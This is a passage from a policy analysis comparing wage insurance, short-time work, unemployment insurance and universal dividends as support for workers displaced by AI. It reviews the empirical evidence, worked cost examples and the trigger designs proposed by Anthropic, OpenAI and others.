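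If a displaced 30-year-old who could have earned $70,000 had a similar setback, they would lose about $6,300 in the first year and a little over $30,000 in total before the effect faded. A subsidy at RTAA's rate would repay about $6,000 of that over two years. The comparison is rough, because a graduate in a recession has fewer choices than someone who takes a lower-paid job to get a subsidy. But it shows how a fairly small subsidy could encourage a young person to take a job that leads to much larger losses in earnings.

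Staying unemployed also hurts job prospects, though it may harm young graduates less than taking a job that doesn't need a degree. John Nunley and colleagues applied for business-related jobs with fictitious résumés of recent college graduates, whose degrees ranged from finance to English. Applicants working in jobs that didn't need a degree got about 30 percent fewer interview requests than those in suitable jobs, while a spell of unemployment made no clear difference. Other résumé experiments, covering a wider range of jobs, have found that employers respond less often the longer an applicant has been out of work. So the argument that wage insurance gets people back to work before their offers get worse may be weaker for a junior consultant than for a 55-year-old machinist.

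The answer also depends on whether the old profession recovers. If hiring of junior analysts picks up within a year, an analyst who has become a receptionist has set back their career. If AI has permanently reduced the number of analysts, waiting for another analyst's job is the worse mistake, and a lower-paid start in a growing field could be the better choice. Neither the analyst nor the government can know in advance which will happen. A subsidy that declined each year but continued when the worker moved to a second, better job would at least not penalize people for correcting a bad choice.

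The closest evidence on well-paid people comes from Germany, where high earners made the most use of the scheme. They typically took jobs in smaller firms or different industries, and most of their wage losses were permanent. In a telephone survey of 300 recipients, about two thirds said the payment had helped them take the job but had not been decisive. This is a disappointing result if the aim is to get people back to work faster. Payments to people who would have taken the job anyway can still compensate them for a loss they could not avoid, but two years of payments cover little of a permanent loss.

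## Does short-time work help when the jobs are not coming back?

Short-time work did well in past recessions partly because the lost orders came back. Work that AI has taken over may never return, and the government could end up paying people to stay in jobs that have no future.

### Insuring jobs or insuring workers

In a recession, governments can insure workers through unemployment insurance (UI) or insure their jobs through short-time work. Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre (2022), in *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs during Recessions?*, conclude that a country needs both, because short-time work suits temporary shocks and UI suits lasting ones.

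In a German survey from the pandemic, people on short-time work had higher incomes than people on unemployment insurance and were more likely to have something else to fall back on, such as a partner's pay. They had also lost less, because they still had a job. Judged only by need, a dollar does more good when spent on unemployment insurance than on short-time work.

Short-time work creates less moral hazard than unemployment insurance. An extra dollar of unemployment benefits costs the government $1.50 to $2.50, because people stay unemployed for longer. After the 2008 crisis, an extra euro of short-time work benefits cost about €1.40 in Italy, and the Swiss scheme may have paid for itself. In Italy, workers who lost their jobs after turning 50 could draw unemployment benefits for 12 months instead of 8, and they spent 31 weeks on benefits instead of 23. Layoffs also bunched just after the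 50th birthday, presumably because some workers and employers had agreed to wait. But Italian firms were no more likely to put workers on short time above a wage threshold where the subsidy was 12 percent higher.

Saving a job also has value in itself, but how much depends on when the work returns. Suppose a worker produces €4,000 of output a month in normal times and €2,000 on half hours during a slump. If dismissed instead, the worker takes four months to find a less suitable job and then produces €3,500 a month. The table shows total output over three years.

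| Length of the slump | Worker stays on short time | Worker is dismissed and moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | €132,000 | €112,000 |
| 16 months | €112,000 | €112,000 |
| 24 months | €96,000 | €112,000 |
| Permanent | €72,000 | €112,000 |

In this example, keeping the worker pays off only if the work returns within 16 months. If it never returns, each extra month on short time wastes €1,500 of output the worker could have produced elsewhere.

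Earnings records fit this argument. Three years after going on short time in the Great Recession, German workers had fully recovered their earnings. Italian workers' earnings were still down 30 percent, and their incomes were approaching those of people who had been laid off. Giupponi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Italy's much longer recession, which eventually forced firms to dismiss the people they had kept, though a comparison of two countries can't rule out other explanations.

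Short-time work can also hold back more productive firms. Italian firms that were less productive than average before the crisis were twice as likely to use the scheme, and it saved fewer jobs at those firms. In areas where more firms had access to it, highly productive firms grew more slowly. That effect was small, but far fewer people were on short time then than during the pandemic.

### What a longer limit did in Germany

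In 2012 German firms could draw Kurzarbeit for six months. The labor minister, Ursula von der Leyen, ruled out a longer limit on November 25, then announced on December 7 that the limit would double to twelve months. Firms could not have planned for the change. A firm that had started in July could now continue until the following June, while one that had started in May had already used up its six months.

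Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Time Work Extensions*, used this accident to compare workers at firms that started short-time work just too early to benefit with workers at firms that started late enough. To allow for seasonal differences, they also used firms that went on short time in 2011. After a year, the share of workers in a job differed by 0.3 percentage points between the two groups, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Fitzenberger and colleagues, at the IAB research institute, report no difference for up to 48 months.

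The longer support did raise pay, which grew five to six percentage points more over four years at the firms that could use it. This is a large gap, since average pay at firms that went on short time in 2012 rose by about 11 percent over the same period. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that firms whose support ran out kept their staff by holding down pay, so the extra six months mostly paid for raises. They also found that job losses were smallest in the groups of firms where pay adjusted most.

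Economists call this a windfall effect: public money pays for jobs that would have existed without it. In this case, employees got much of the benefit. Those who moved from firms with shorter support to another employer fully made up the difference in pay.

This result may not apply to a worse slump. The feared recession never arrived in 2013, and the German labor market was soon booming, so firms needed the extra months less. Brinkmann and colleagues found similar results in areas with high unemployment, but accept that longer support might save jobs in a more severe crisis. Longer support might also save more jobs where firms can't easily adjust pay. In their model, it raises employment by about 1 point if every firm can cut pay, and by nearly 10 points if one firm in twenty can't. Smaller German firms that didn't publish full accounts were more likely to save jobs with the longer support.

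Firms that use Kurzarbeit for the maximum period lose staff faster once it ends. Most of the workers who leave at that point go straight to another employer. The chance of becoming unemployed rises by less than 0.4 percentage points, with no clear jump even in areas with high unemployment. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that long spells of short-time work mainly delay moves to other firms.

A more favorable interpretation is that short-time work let these people look for a job while still employed, so they avoided the damage that unemployment does to later pay. The data can't show whether this is right, because firms that use up every month are usually in worse trouble than firms that stop early. In either case, workers could move directly to new jobs only because other employers were hiring.

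### Saved jobs and windfalls in France

Evidence from France shows that much of the spending on short-time work can go to jobs that were never in danger. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, studied the 2009 recession, when some local labor offices approved far more applications than others. The researchers could therefore compare firms with similar problems but different access to the scheme. They sorted the firms into fifths by how much their hours were likely to fall.

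In the hardest-hit fifth of firms, short-time work saved about six jobs for every ten workers put on it. In the other four fifths, it saved no detectable number of jobs, and firms reduced their hours. For example, a firm whose orders have dropped by 5 percent may not intend to dismiss anyone, but it will send people home on Fridays if the government pays for the missing hours.

Each job that short-time work saved in the hardest-hit firms cost €2,700, or 7 percent of the annual cost of employing someone. Including the money that went to all the other firms raises the cost to 45 percent. Cahuc and colleagues still consider short-time work cheaper than a general wage subsidy, because firms can limit it to workers at risk and to hours not worked.

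In a summary of the research, Cahuc and colleagues recommend subsidizing only large cuts in hours, since people who lose an hour or two a week are rarely about to be dismissed. This would remove many of the windfalls they found, but it wouldn't exclude firms whose work has gone for good, because they may have the largest cuts. A large fall in work is a poor guide to how long the fall will last. The hardest-hit French firms that used the scheme grew faster over the next two years, so many of their problems were temporary.

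### The dispute over Germany's 24-month limit

The German government doubled the limit on Kurzarbeit again in December 2024, from 12 months to 24. A year later it extended the longer limit to the end of 2026, after the coalition parties agreed on this in November 2025. Pappelbaum (2025), in *Kurzarbeitergeld verlängert*, reports that the aim was to stabilize employment and let firms plan ahead. The government argued that without the extension trained employees would lose their jobs, and firms would have to hire and train new people once work returned.

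The union federation DGB made a similar case. Many firms had been on short time since the beginning of 2025 and were about to reach the old limit, and the federation said the extension could save jobs and keep know-how in those firms. The federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, called the decision understandable in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), but asked that firms use the extra months more for training.

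The employers' federation was much less enthusiastic, although its members would receive the support. BDA's *Kurzarbeitergeld löst keine strukturellen Probleme* (2025) warned that badly used short-time work helps neither employers nor workers and burdens an unemployment insurance fund whose reserves are already exhausted.

Fitzenberger and colleagues opposed the extension outright. German industry has been shrinking for years, energy is expensive, and Chinese competitors have caught up with its technology. The government assumes that the work will return, but Fitzenberger and colleagues think much of it probably won't. In that case, another year of Kurzarbeit supports unviable business models and keeps skilled people away from growing firms. The pandemic was different because the shock was temporary, and hotels and restaurants, among the main users of long spells, had less need to change.

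Fitzenberger and colleagues also expect skilled workers to find new jobs quickly once the economy picks up, because Germany has a shortage of them. This is less convincing, because displaced workers in Germany tend to lose earnings for years. They also concede that nobody can be sure what kind of slump it is until afterwards. But the best direct evidence on longer support, from the 2012 extension, shows no jobs saved even when the work did return.

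### Ways to limit misuse

Fitzenberger and colleagues propose keeping Kurzarbeit but changing the rules for firms that use it for a long time. One change would make employers pay a larger share of the cost over time. A firm that expects its orders to return would presumably stay in the scheme, while one with little hope of recovery would leave sooner.

The best evidence on employer payments comes from France, where the government has changed them repeatedly. *The Deadweight Loss of Short-Time Work* (Vieira, 2024) records 15 reforms of the scheme between 2008 and 2024. When the government cut what firms paid, more people went on short time, those already on it worked fewer hours, and public spending rose, but unemployment did not fall significantly. In Vieira's model, raising firms' costs by half would eliminate about 90 percent of the scheme's deficit and raise the dismissal rate by only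 0.03 percentage points.

These estimates probably make the choice look easier than it is. Governments tend to cut what firms pay as a recession worsens, which makes any jobs saved harder to detect, even though Vieira accounts for economic growth. The French reforms usually changed workers' benefits at the same time. The Italian scheme saved the most jobs at firms short of cash, which would also find higher payments hardest to afford. Charging more only after the first six months would give those firms some protection. Vieira's model also supports lower charges in a deep recession, about 30 percent of the wage instead of 60 percent in normal times.

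Experience rating would recover some of the money from firms in good years. This would spare firms that are short of cash now and discourage firms from using short-time work whenever business is slow. Giupponi and colleagues cite evidence that fewer firms use short-time work when experience rating is stricter, and that similar charges for unemployment insurance reduce layoffs. But a drop in use does not show that the right firms stopped using it. Charges on future payroll would do little to deter a firm that planned to close or shrink.

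Another proposal is to require training once a firm has used Kurzarbeit for six months. In the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5 percent of workers on Kurzarbeit used the time for training, and only 10 percent of firms offered it. The pandemic made courses hard to run, and most workers expected to go back to the same job. But even between 2022 and mid-2024, when the government refunded part of firms' social insurance contributions if they trained workers on short time, few firms took up the offer.

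Simpler rules might encourage more firms to use subsidized courses. Andres and Meier, in the ifo Institut's *Schnelldienst* (2026), say that the 120-hour minimum for these courses and the four-year wait before someone can take another one deter firms, especially small ones. Compulsory training would put more people on courses, but it could lead firms to book the cheapest course that satisfied the rules.

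Paying people to move to another firm would most directly address the delay that Brinkmann and colleagues found. During the pandemic, Spain combined short-time work with training and with incentives to leave for another employer. Andres and Meier suggest higher benefits for people on short time who retrain or change jobs. However, Fitzenberger and colleagues say there is still no reliable evidence on the effects of the Spanish rules, or of linking short-time work to training in this way.

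Andres and Meier also want to shorten the maximum period of Kurzarbeit, arguing that more people would then change employers without ending up much worse off. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the studies they cite are about how long people stay on unemployment benefits, and the finding that the gains from short-time work disappear after about three years fits Italy much better than Germany. The 2012 extension supports their proposal better, since workers with less Kurzarbeit were no less likely to be employed.

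*Arbeitswelt*, a news report from July 2026, describes a German government plan to make it easier for people still employed in struggling industries to try out a new job.

### An office whose tasks AI has taken over

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, each earning €4,000 a month, and AI takes over half of their work. If the insurer put all of them on half hours, each would take home about €2,240 a month instead of €2,700. On the earlier figures for childless employees, the employment agency would pay €69,000 a month in allowances, and the insurer would owe another €64,000 a month in contributions for the hours not worked. After a year, the agency would have paid €828,000, and the insurer would still have only enough work for 50 full-time handlers.

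The insurer shouldn't qualify, because the loss of work has to be temporary. But it could argue that lower costs will let it cut prices and win enough customers to fill everyone's hours again, and it might be right. According to Regensburger Nachrichten, firms that wanted more than 12 months under the new limit had to explain why the loss of work was still temporary. An official would find the insurer's forecast very hard to check.

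The hours would also be hard to check. By the end of June 2020, the French labor ministry had examined 3,000 applications and suspected fraud in 850. One of the main irregularities was people working from home while officially on short time.

Higher employer payments would help here, because the insurer knows more about its prospects than the agency does. If it had to pay half of the allowance from the seventh month, keeping all 100 people would cost it an extra €34,500 a month. An insurer that expected new customers might pay that, but one that was putting off layoffs probably wouldn't. Experience rating would have less effect on an insurer that planned to employ fewer people, unless it had to repay a fixed sum regardless of its later payroll.

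Compulsory training would have to prepare claims handlers for work outside their department, and often outside the company. The insurer has little reason to choose such courses carefully or pay for them, so the handlers or the employment agency should choose them.

A reward for moving would be easier to get right. If a handler left for another job after three months of a planned year on short time, the government would save nine months of allowance, or about €6,200. It could pay the handler half of that and still save money, provided the handler would otherwise have stayed. Some would have left anyway, and their bonuses would be windfalls. The people with the best prospects would also leave first, which is a serious problem for a firm waiting for orders but much less so for one that needs 50 fewer people.

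Germany already has a short-time benefit, Transfer-Kurzarbeitergeld, for people whose jobs are going permanently. *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), treats it separately from ordinary Kurzarbeit. Workers typically move into a transfer company, which helps them look for work while they draw the allowance for up to a year. It would suit the 50 surplus handlers better than ordinary Kurzarbeit because it doesn't depend on their old work returning.

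Ordinary short-time work would still make sense for the first few months, while the insurer found out how much work the AI could do and whether the insurer's own business was growing. If the insurer still had no work to fill the missing hours after about six months, the handlers would be better off with help to leave than with another 18 months in half a job.

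## Which schemes can handle many occupations losing jobs at once?

The claims handlers in the last example would have a fair chance of finding office work elsewhere, because only their own insurer is cutting staff. If banks, law firms, software companies and other insurers cut staff at the same time, tens of thousands of people would apply for the same shrinking set of jobs. Most of the evidence on these schemes comes from smaller shocks or temporary recessions.

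When many occupations lose jobs at once, a scheme has to pay people before their savings run out and replace a useful share of a professional salary. It also has to keep working when many people are competing for the same jobs, and help them move into other occupations. The table shows how well each scheme meets these requirements, as governments have run it so far.

| Scheme | How soon it pays | Professional salaries | Many people after the same jobs | Changing occupation |
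|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Only once a new job starts | Excluded by RTAA's $50,000 limit on new pay | Recipients may gain at other people's expense | Cushions low starting pay, but RTAA recipients switched no more than others |
| Short-time work | Usually with the next wages | Covered best: Germany counts pay up to €8,450 a month | Keeps people out of the queue | Holds people in the old job |
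| Flexicurity | Within weeks, for members of a fund | Low cap on benefits | Compulsory search can push others back | Pays for some retraining |
| Unemployment insurance (UI) | Within weeks, but emergency extensions can take months | Low cap on benefits | Does less harm to employment than in normal times | Buys time to search, little else |

### Paying people in time

In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 37 percent of Americans said they could not cover a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Even a large benefit mostly fails these people if it arrives three months late.

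The more suddenly jobs are lost, the harder it is to pay benefits on time. Goldman Sachs forecasts about 1.5 million displaced workers a year, which would add roughly 29,000 unemployment claims a week to the 211,000 that Americans file now. State offices could absorb that 14 percent rise. If ten years of these losses came in one year, claims would more than double to about 500,000 a week and stay there all year. That is far below the pandemic peak of 6.6 million, but the pandemic surge faded within months.

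Many states have not replaced the benefit computer systems that failed in 2020. Anthropic notes that these systems took months to add emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. It wants new ones that can change benefits quickly and check identities across states as claims arrive. Simple rules would help as much as better software, because an office can add 13 weeks of payments at the existing rate without learning anything new about the claimant, but can't quickly investigate why a job disappeared, approve a course and check attendance.

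Fast payment also depends on who qualifies. When Congress opened unemployment benefits to freelancers and gig workers in 2020, as many as 88 percent of unemployed people received them. Equitable Growth reports that the share was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida, and links the gap mainly to Florida's short limit on how long people can receive benefits. More than 20 percent of Florida's claimants used up their benefits that year, compared with 6 percent nationally.

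Short-time work can start faster because employers already know everyone's pay and pay the allowance with the wages. This let Germany support about 6 million people in April 2020, but employers had to advance the money, and many of them had used the scheme before. A country that set up a scheme during the emergency would have neither an arrangement for employers to advance the money nor employers with experience of using it.

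Wage insurance is the slowest scheme, since it pays nothing until someone finds a job. Workers eligible for RTAA, the American program for workers who lose jobs to trade, took more than a year on average to find one. Workers therefore also need a good unemployment benefit while they search. Notice periods help too. Danish salaried staff can get up to six months' notice, while American federal law requires 60 days, and only for large layoffs at employers with at least 100 staff.

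### What a professional would receive

Caps make most of these schemes weak insurance for professionals. Savings vary a great deal among high earners, and a household that bought its home on two salaries still owes the full mortgage payment when one salary stops. The usual defense of caps is that high earners have savings and that generous benefits would let them wait too long for the perfect job.

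Short-time work does better because it replaces a share of lost pay up to a much higher limit. But it only applies while the employer still has a job to offer, so it wouldn't help associates whose law firm has decided to manage with fewer of them. For people who have been dismissed, the choice is between raising the caps on ordinary benefits and adding private or union top-ups, as many Danes and Swedes do. Top-ups spread the risk across one profession, so they work less well when AI hits the whole profession at once. A fund for translators, for example, would face its heaviest claims just as its contributions fell sharply.

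### Crowding among job seekers

When jobs are scarce, one person's quicker return to work can keep someone else unemployed for longer. Suppose 1,000 former claims handlers in a city are looking for office work, and employers fill 200 office jobs a month regardless of who applies. Each person has a one-in-five chance of getting a job that month. If wage insurance leads 100 of them to search 50% harder, that group can expect about 29 jobs instead of 20, and the other 900 people can expect about 171 instead of 180. A comparison of the two groups would make the insurance look very effective, although it created no jobs. If all 1,000 had the insurance and searched harder, they would still share 200 jobs.

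The best test of whether this happens comes from France. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a program for graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each graduate a dedicated adviser and earned up to €2,100 if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it. The researchers randomly chose whether none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible graduates in each of 235 local job markets would be offered the program, then randomly chose which graduates got the offer. They could therefore compare graduates without the offer in areas that had the program with graduates in areas that had no program.

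After eight months, unemployed graduates with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same area without it. But the graduates without it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in areas with no program. Nearly all of the apparent gain was jobs shifting from graduates without the offer to those with it. By twelve months, the difference between graduates with and without the offer had disappeared.

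Only about a third of the people offered the program took part, so the researchers also estimated the effect per participant. For every 1,000 participants, 36 more people found long-term jobs, while 48 fewer of the roughly 2,300 non-participants around them did. The margin of error is wide, and the data are also consistent with no net effect. In an ordinary trial, with no program-free areas for comparison, the program would have appeared to create 57 jobs.

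The losses to other people were concentrated in the weakest job markets, where unemployment averaged 11 percent. Graduates there who were not offered the program were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job, while Crépon and colleagues found no clear loss elsewhere. The program's apparent benefit to participants was also largest in these weak markets.

The losses also seemed larger in occupations where young graduates compete mainly with one another, such as law, finance and teaching. This pattern appeared for fixed-term contracts but not for long-term jobs overall. Men accounted for most of the effects, and the researchers could not fully explain why women's results were so different. The evidence is uneven, but it concerns the kind of people AI may displace.

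### Why harder searching creates few jobs in a slump

The explanation comes from a theory of hiring by the economists Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, which Crépon and colleagues simplify. A firm with n workers hires until

α × a × n^(α−1) = w + c(r + s)/q

The left side is what one more worker adds to output, where a is productivity. Each extra worker adds less than the one before because the firm can't quickly get more managers or equipment, and α, a number between zero and one, represents this effect. The right side is what that worker costs, which is the wage, w, plus the cost of hiring. Keeping a job open for a period costs c, and q is the chance of filling it in that period. The interest rate, r, and the rate at which jobs end, s, spread the hiring cost over the time the worker is likely to stay.

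If people search harder, firms fill jobs sooner and hiring gets cheaper. Firms then take on more people until the next one is no longer worth the cost. In a slump, firms have so many applicants that they fill jobs almost at once. Hiring already costs them almost nothing, so making it cheaper creates hardly any jobs. If each extra worker added as much output as the one before, firms would create a job for nearly everyone who searched harder, and those people would not crowd out other applicants.

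This changes how generous unemployment benefits should be. The usual formula weighs the protection that benefits give against the job searching they discourage. *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Landais, Michaillat and Saez, 2016) adds a correction for how benefits affect the number of openings per job seeker. Higher benefits can raise this number by easing competition for jobs, but they can also lower it by pushing up wages, which leads firms to open fewer jobs.

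A companion paper, Landais and colleagues (2018), concludes from American evidence that the stronger effect of benefits is to ease competition for jobs, so benefits should rise in slumps and fall in booms. With the French results, the best replacement rate in their model is 10 percentage points above the rate given by the usual formula, and another 5 points higher in bad times. If the usual formula gave 50 percent, the best rate in a slump would be about 65 percent.

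### What crowding does to each scheme

Wage insurance suffers most from crowding because it works by getting people to search sooner and accept less. Nobody seems to have tested it the way the French tested job counseling, so its effect on other job seekers is unknown. In an interview in the newsletter Empiricrafting, Marinescu accepted that it would increase competition wherever recipients looked for work, but argued that it also makes people willing to consider jobs they would otherwise ignore. That would relieve crowding among claims handlers, but those who applied for receptionist jobs would compete with receptionists who earn less to begin with and might have no wage insurance.

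Crowding also raises the cost of wage insurance. If displaced workers used to earn $80,000 and the available jobs pay $64,000, a subsidy of half the gap is $8,000 a year. If so many people apply that employers can cut their offers by 10 percent, to $57,600, the subsidy rises 40 percent, to $11,200. The savings shrink too. RTAA probably paid for itself because people stopped drawing benefits and started paying taxes sooner, but if each recipient takes a job that someone else would have filled, that other person draws the benefits instead. A strict cap on each worker's subsidy would protect the budget at the expense of the workers whose pay had fallen furthest.

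Danish rules that make everyone apply for jobs have the same weakness, and the Danish trials found signs of it even when jobs were plentiful. When there are too many applicants, officials could require fewer applications and put more people on courses. Courses take time away from job search, which is called the lock-in effect, but this matters much less when applicants far outnumber jobs. Short-time work also keeps people from competing for vacancies, which is a good reason to use it early in a shock, before anyone knows which jobs will come back.

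Crowding is mainly a short-run problem. Marinescu warns against assuming a fixed number of jobs, since a technology that raises output can also create work elsewhere. Higher productivity or more equipment raises the left side of the equation, and firms hire more. The time this takes matters a great deal to someone whose benefits last six months.

### Moving to another occupation

Many occupations that people displaced by AI might choose are slow or expensive to enter because they require a license. About 24 percent of American workers hold a license or certification. Anthropic proposes giving federal money to states that recognize each other's licenses or shorten the route to one, as long as they don't loosen the rules on what licensed workers may do. It cites research finding that licensing reduces employment and raises prices with no net benefit.

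Recognizing licenses from other states would help a nurse move from Ohio to Texas, but it wouldn't help an accountant become a nurse. The accountant needs shorter training, and regulators can shorten it only so far in jobs where mistakes injure people. Professionals who change occupations also lose the value of the license they already have. A lawyer's license takes years to earn, and employers outside the law won't pay extra for it.

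Skills that fit only one occupation lose more of their value when job losses are widespread. Claims handlers laid off by one insurer can use their skills at another, but if all insurers need fewer handlers, they have to change occupation. At first they may apply for many jobs that don't suit them, which slows hiring for everyone because employers have to sort through the applications.

Training places are also limited. A college might have workshops and placements for 200 trainee electricians a year. If 2,000 former office workers apply, most will have to wait or choose something else. If the college did train all 2,000, they would compete with one another for the same jobs. No one knows which occupations will still need people in a few years, either. A claims handler who retrains in medical coding, for example, might lose that job too, because software can read medical records as well as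 insurance claims.

Marinescu agrees that the jobs people move to may not be safe two years later, and would let people claim again if they lost those jobs. This is reasonable insurance, but people could still spend two years on the wrong course. Governments can reduce that risk by spreading training places over many occupations and adding places only where employers are hiring. Better job matching would help a little. Anthropic recommends AI tools that suggest suitable jobs, but acknowledges that trials in several countries found only modest effects.

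Anthropic also suggests federal investment accounts that workers could use for retraining, moving or qualifications. These would help only if the money went in early. A $1,000 deposit growing at 6 percent a year is worth about $1,340 after five years, and Anthropic says the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that came soon.

If the problem is a shortage of jobs rather than skills, governments can fund more jobs directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both favor more public money for care and education, which already lack staff. That would employ displaced workers and reduce crowding in other occupations. These jobs would not match professional pay, so a displaced analyst who became a teaching assistant would still need wage insurance to replace some of the lost income.

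### Two programs in one plan

Some proposals set up programs that can grow with the shock, so governments don't have to guess its size in advance. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu pairs AI Adjustment Insurance with a Digital Dividend, a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce across the economy, the government would raise the dividend to something closer to an income guarantee.

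Marinescu wants to start with a small payment before people need it, because legislatures are slow and workers should be able to count on being covered. A government that already pays everyone $20 a month can raise the payment to $500 without creating a new system. The dividend would also reach people whom American benefits miss. Most of the country's safety net, including food stamps for adults without disabilities or children, requires people to work or look for work, which makes little sense when there aren't enough jobs.

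A universal payment also doesn't require officials to decide why someone lost a job. But it spreads money thinly. If a tenth of adults had lost their jobs, about 90 cents of every dollar would go to people who hadn't, unless the government taxed some of it back. The small version would make little difference to a displaced analyst, who would depend on the insurance half of the plan. That half requires officials to certify that AI caused the layoff. Marinescu suggests they check whether the occupation is exposed to AI and whether the firm has recently invested in it, and accepts that they would make mistakes.

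### Triggers and how they fail

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 sorts its recommendations into three tiers by the national unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it recommends capped wage insurance, training grants and the licensing reforms. At about 10 percent, it recommends automatic extensions of unemployment benefits in every state, help for workers in the hardest-hit industries and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. It also supports rules, binding on every firm, to manage how fast companies displace workers. In the top tier, with unemployment above its historical peaks, benefits would last even longer and move toward a single rate for everyone.

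The common rate would stop protecting professional salaries just when more professionals needed that protection. Anthropic's reason is that benefits proportional to old salaries are harder to justify, on grounds of fairness or cost, once unemployment lasts for years. The top tier also pays more wage insurance for longer, although crowding would then make it least effective at getting people back to work. It may still be worth having as compensation for lower pay.

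Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an AI Dividend with broader triggers. Payments would begin only if AI displaced American workers on a meaningful scale, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three possible signals but doesn't say what level of each would start the payments. Some of the money would go to training and government oversight of AI, and the rest directly to Americans.

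OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes first getting existing programs working properly, then adding cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds". The summary doesn't define the thresholds. In August, OpenAI gave grants to groups that might define them, which it lists in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One recipient is a commission run by two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, that will match signs of disruption to plans for low, moderate and high disruption. Another recipient, the Progressive Policy Institute, will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when an occupation changes broadly. The results are due in 2027.

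| Proposal | Signal | Why it could come late | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | National unemployment rate | People who stop looking don't count as unemployed | An ordinary recession raises it too |
| Bores | Sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work | People may search for a year before giving up | More people reach retirement age |
| Bores | Falling pay in affected sectors | Cutting junior staff raises average pay | A growing sector hires many beginners |
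| Bores | Fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth | Statisticians revise productivity figures long afterwards | The workforce has stopped growing for other reasons |
| Progressive Policy Institute | Broad change in an occupation | Household surveys include few people from any one occupation | Employers give the same work a new job title |

Anthropic's 10 percent threshold is high. In the Great Recession, American unemployment reached 10 percent only in October 2009, almost two years after the recession began, and fell below it the next month. Going from 5 to 10 percent would put about 8.5 million more people out of work. The top threshold is also ambiguous, because the record is 14.8 percent in the monthly figures kept since 1948 but about 25 percent if estimates for 1933 are included. Anthropic also says governments should watch labor force participation, underemployment,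 wages and labor's share of national income, but not what levels of these would justify acting sooner.

Average pay can rise when firms cut junior jobs. If a firm has ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $110,000, the average is $80,000. If it lets half the juniors go, the average rises to $90,000. Given how AI has affected hiring so far, a trigger based on average pay might show improvement where jobs are being lost. Statisticians could avoid this by tracking the same people's pay over time, or pay within each age group. They could measure participation only among people aged 25 to 54, so that retirement doesn't distort the figure.

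Starting too early does more harm with some measures than with others. If the government lengthened unemployment benefits during a recession unrelated to AI, it would still help people who needed it, and few would draw the extra weeks once jobs returned. It therefore makes sense to set a low trigger for longer benefits and let any one of several signals activate them. But if a banking crisis pushed unemployment to 10 percent, limiting the use of AI would do nothing about the cause and could make the slump worse, so rules to slow AI use would need separate evidence that AI was responsible.

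Insurance that starts paying when employment in an occupation falls would respond to job losses that a national average hides, and workers wouldn't have to prove why they lost their jobs. But employment in an occupation can fall because firms stop hiring, even if existing workers keep their jobs. The insurance would then have almost nobody to pay unless it also covered people who couldn't get into the occupation.

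The AI companies have a stake in where these thresholds are set. A high threshold lets them sell AI for years before any new tax or limit applies, and helping workers after a layoff makes layoffs easier to defend. But their proposals aren't purely self-serving. Anthropic has pointed out that the taxes it discusses would reduce its own revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, and it wants AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their products. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes much of OpenAI's plan despite the company's financial interest, but objects to tying aid to displacement in particular industries, which it compares to the narrow rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Marinescu's plan is independent of both companies, though she sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

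Super PACs linked to AI companies also spent heavily in Bores's race, according to WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, and Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The spending may have had more to do with the AI safety law Bores had sponsored in New York than with the dividend. Companies will probably have the best data on how fast AI is spreading through offices, and a trigger could use that data, but a statistical agency should collect it and Congress should set the trigger level.

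## What each scheme costs per worker and at scale

A government that sets an automatic trigger agrees to pay whatever the scheme costs. The net cost depends on how many people qualify, how much each receives, and how much the government recovers through extra tax and lower spending on other benefits. There is a detailed estimate of the amount recovered for RTAA, the American wage insurance program.

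### What a public dollar buys

Economists compare public programs by their marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which is what recipients would pay for a benefit divided by its net cost to the government. If a government gives someone $1,000 in cash and nobody's behavior changes, the recipient values it at $1,000 and it costs $1,000, so the MVPF is 1. If the recipient works less and pays $250 less tax, the net cost rises to $1,250 and the MVPF falls to 0.8. If the money instead helps the recipient earn more and pay $500 of extra tax, the net cost falls to $500 and the MVPF is 2. If the extra tax covers the whole $1,000, the program pays for itself and economists call its MVPF infinite.

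Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated the marginal value of public funds for 133 American policy changes. Most programs for adults scored between 0.5 and 2. The average for spending on the health and education of low-income children was more than 5, largely because those children paid more tax as adults. Hyman and colleagues cite estimates between 0.4 and 1 for unemployment insurance (UI), and one of 2.7 for training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

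A program with a low MVPF can still be worth funding. If UI has an MVPF of 0.8 and a tax cut for well-off people has one of 2, each dollar of net cost to the government provides 80 cents of benefit to someone who has just lost a job or $2 to someone who hasn't, and many voters would still choose UI. A program that pays for itself avoids this trade-off, which is why the RTAA result attracted attention.

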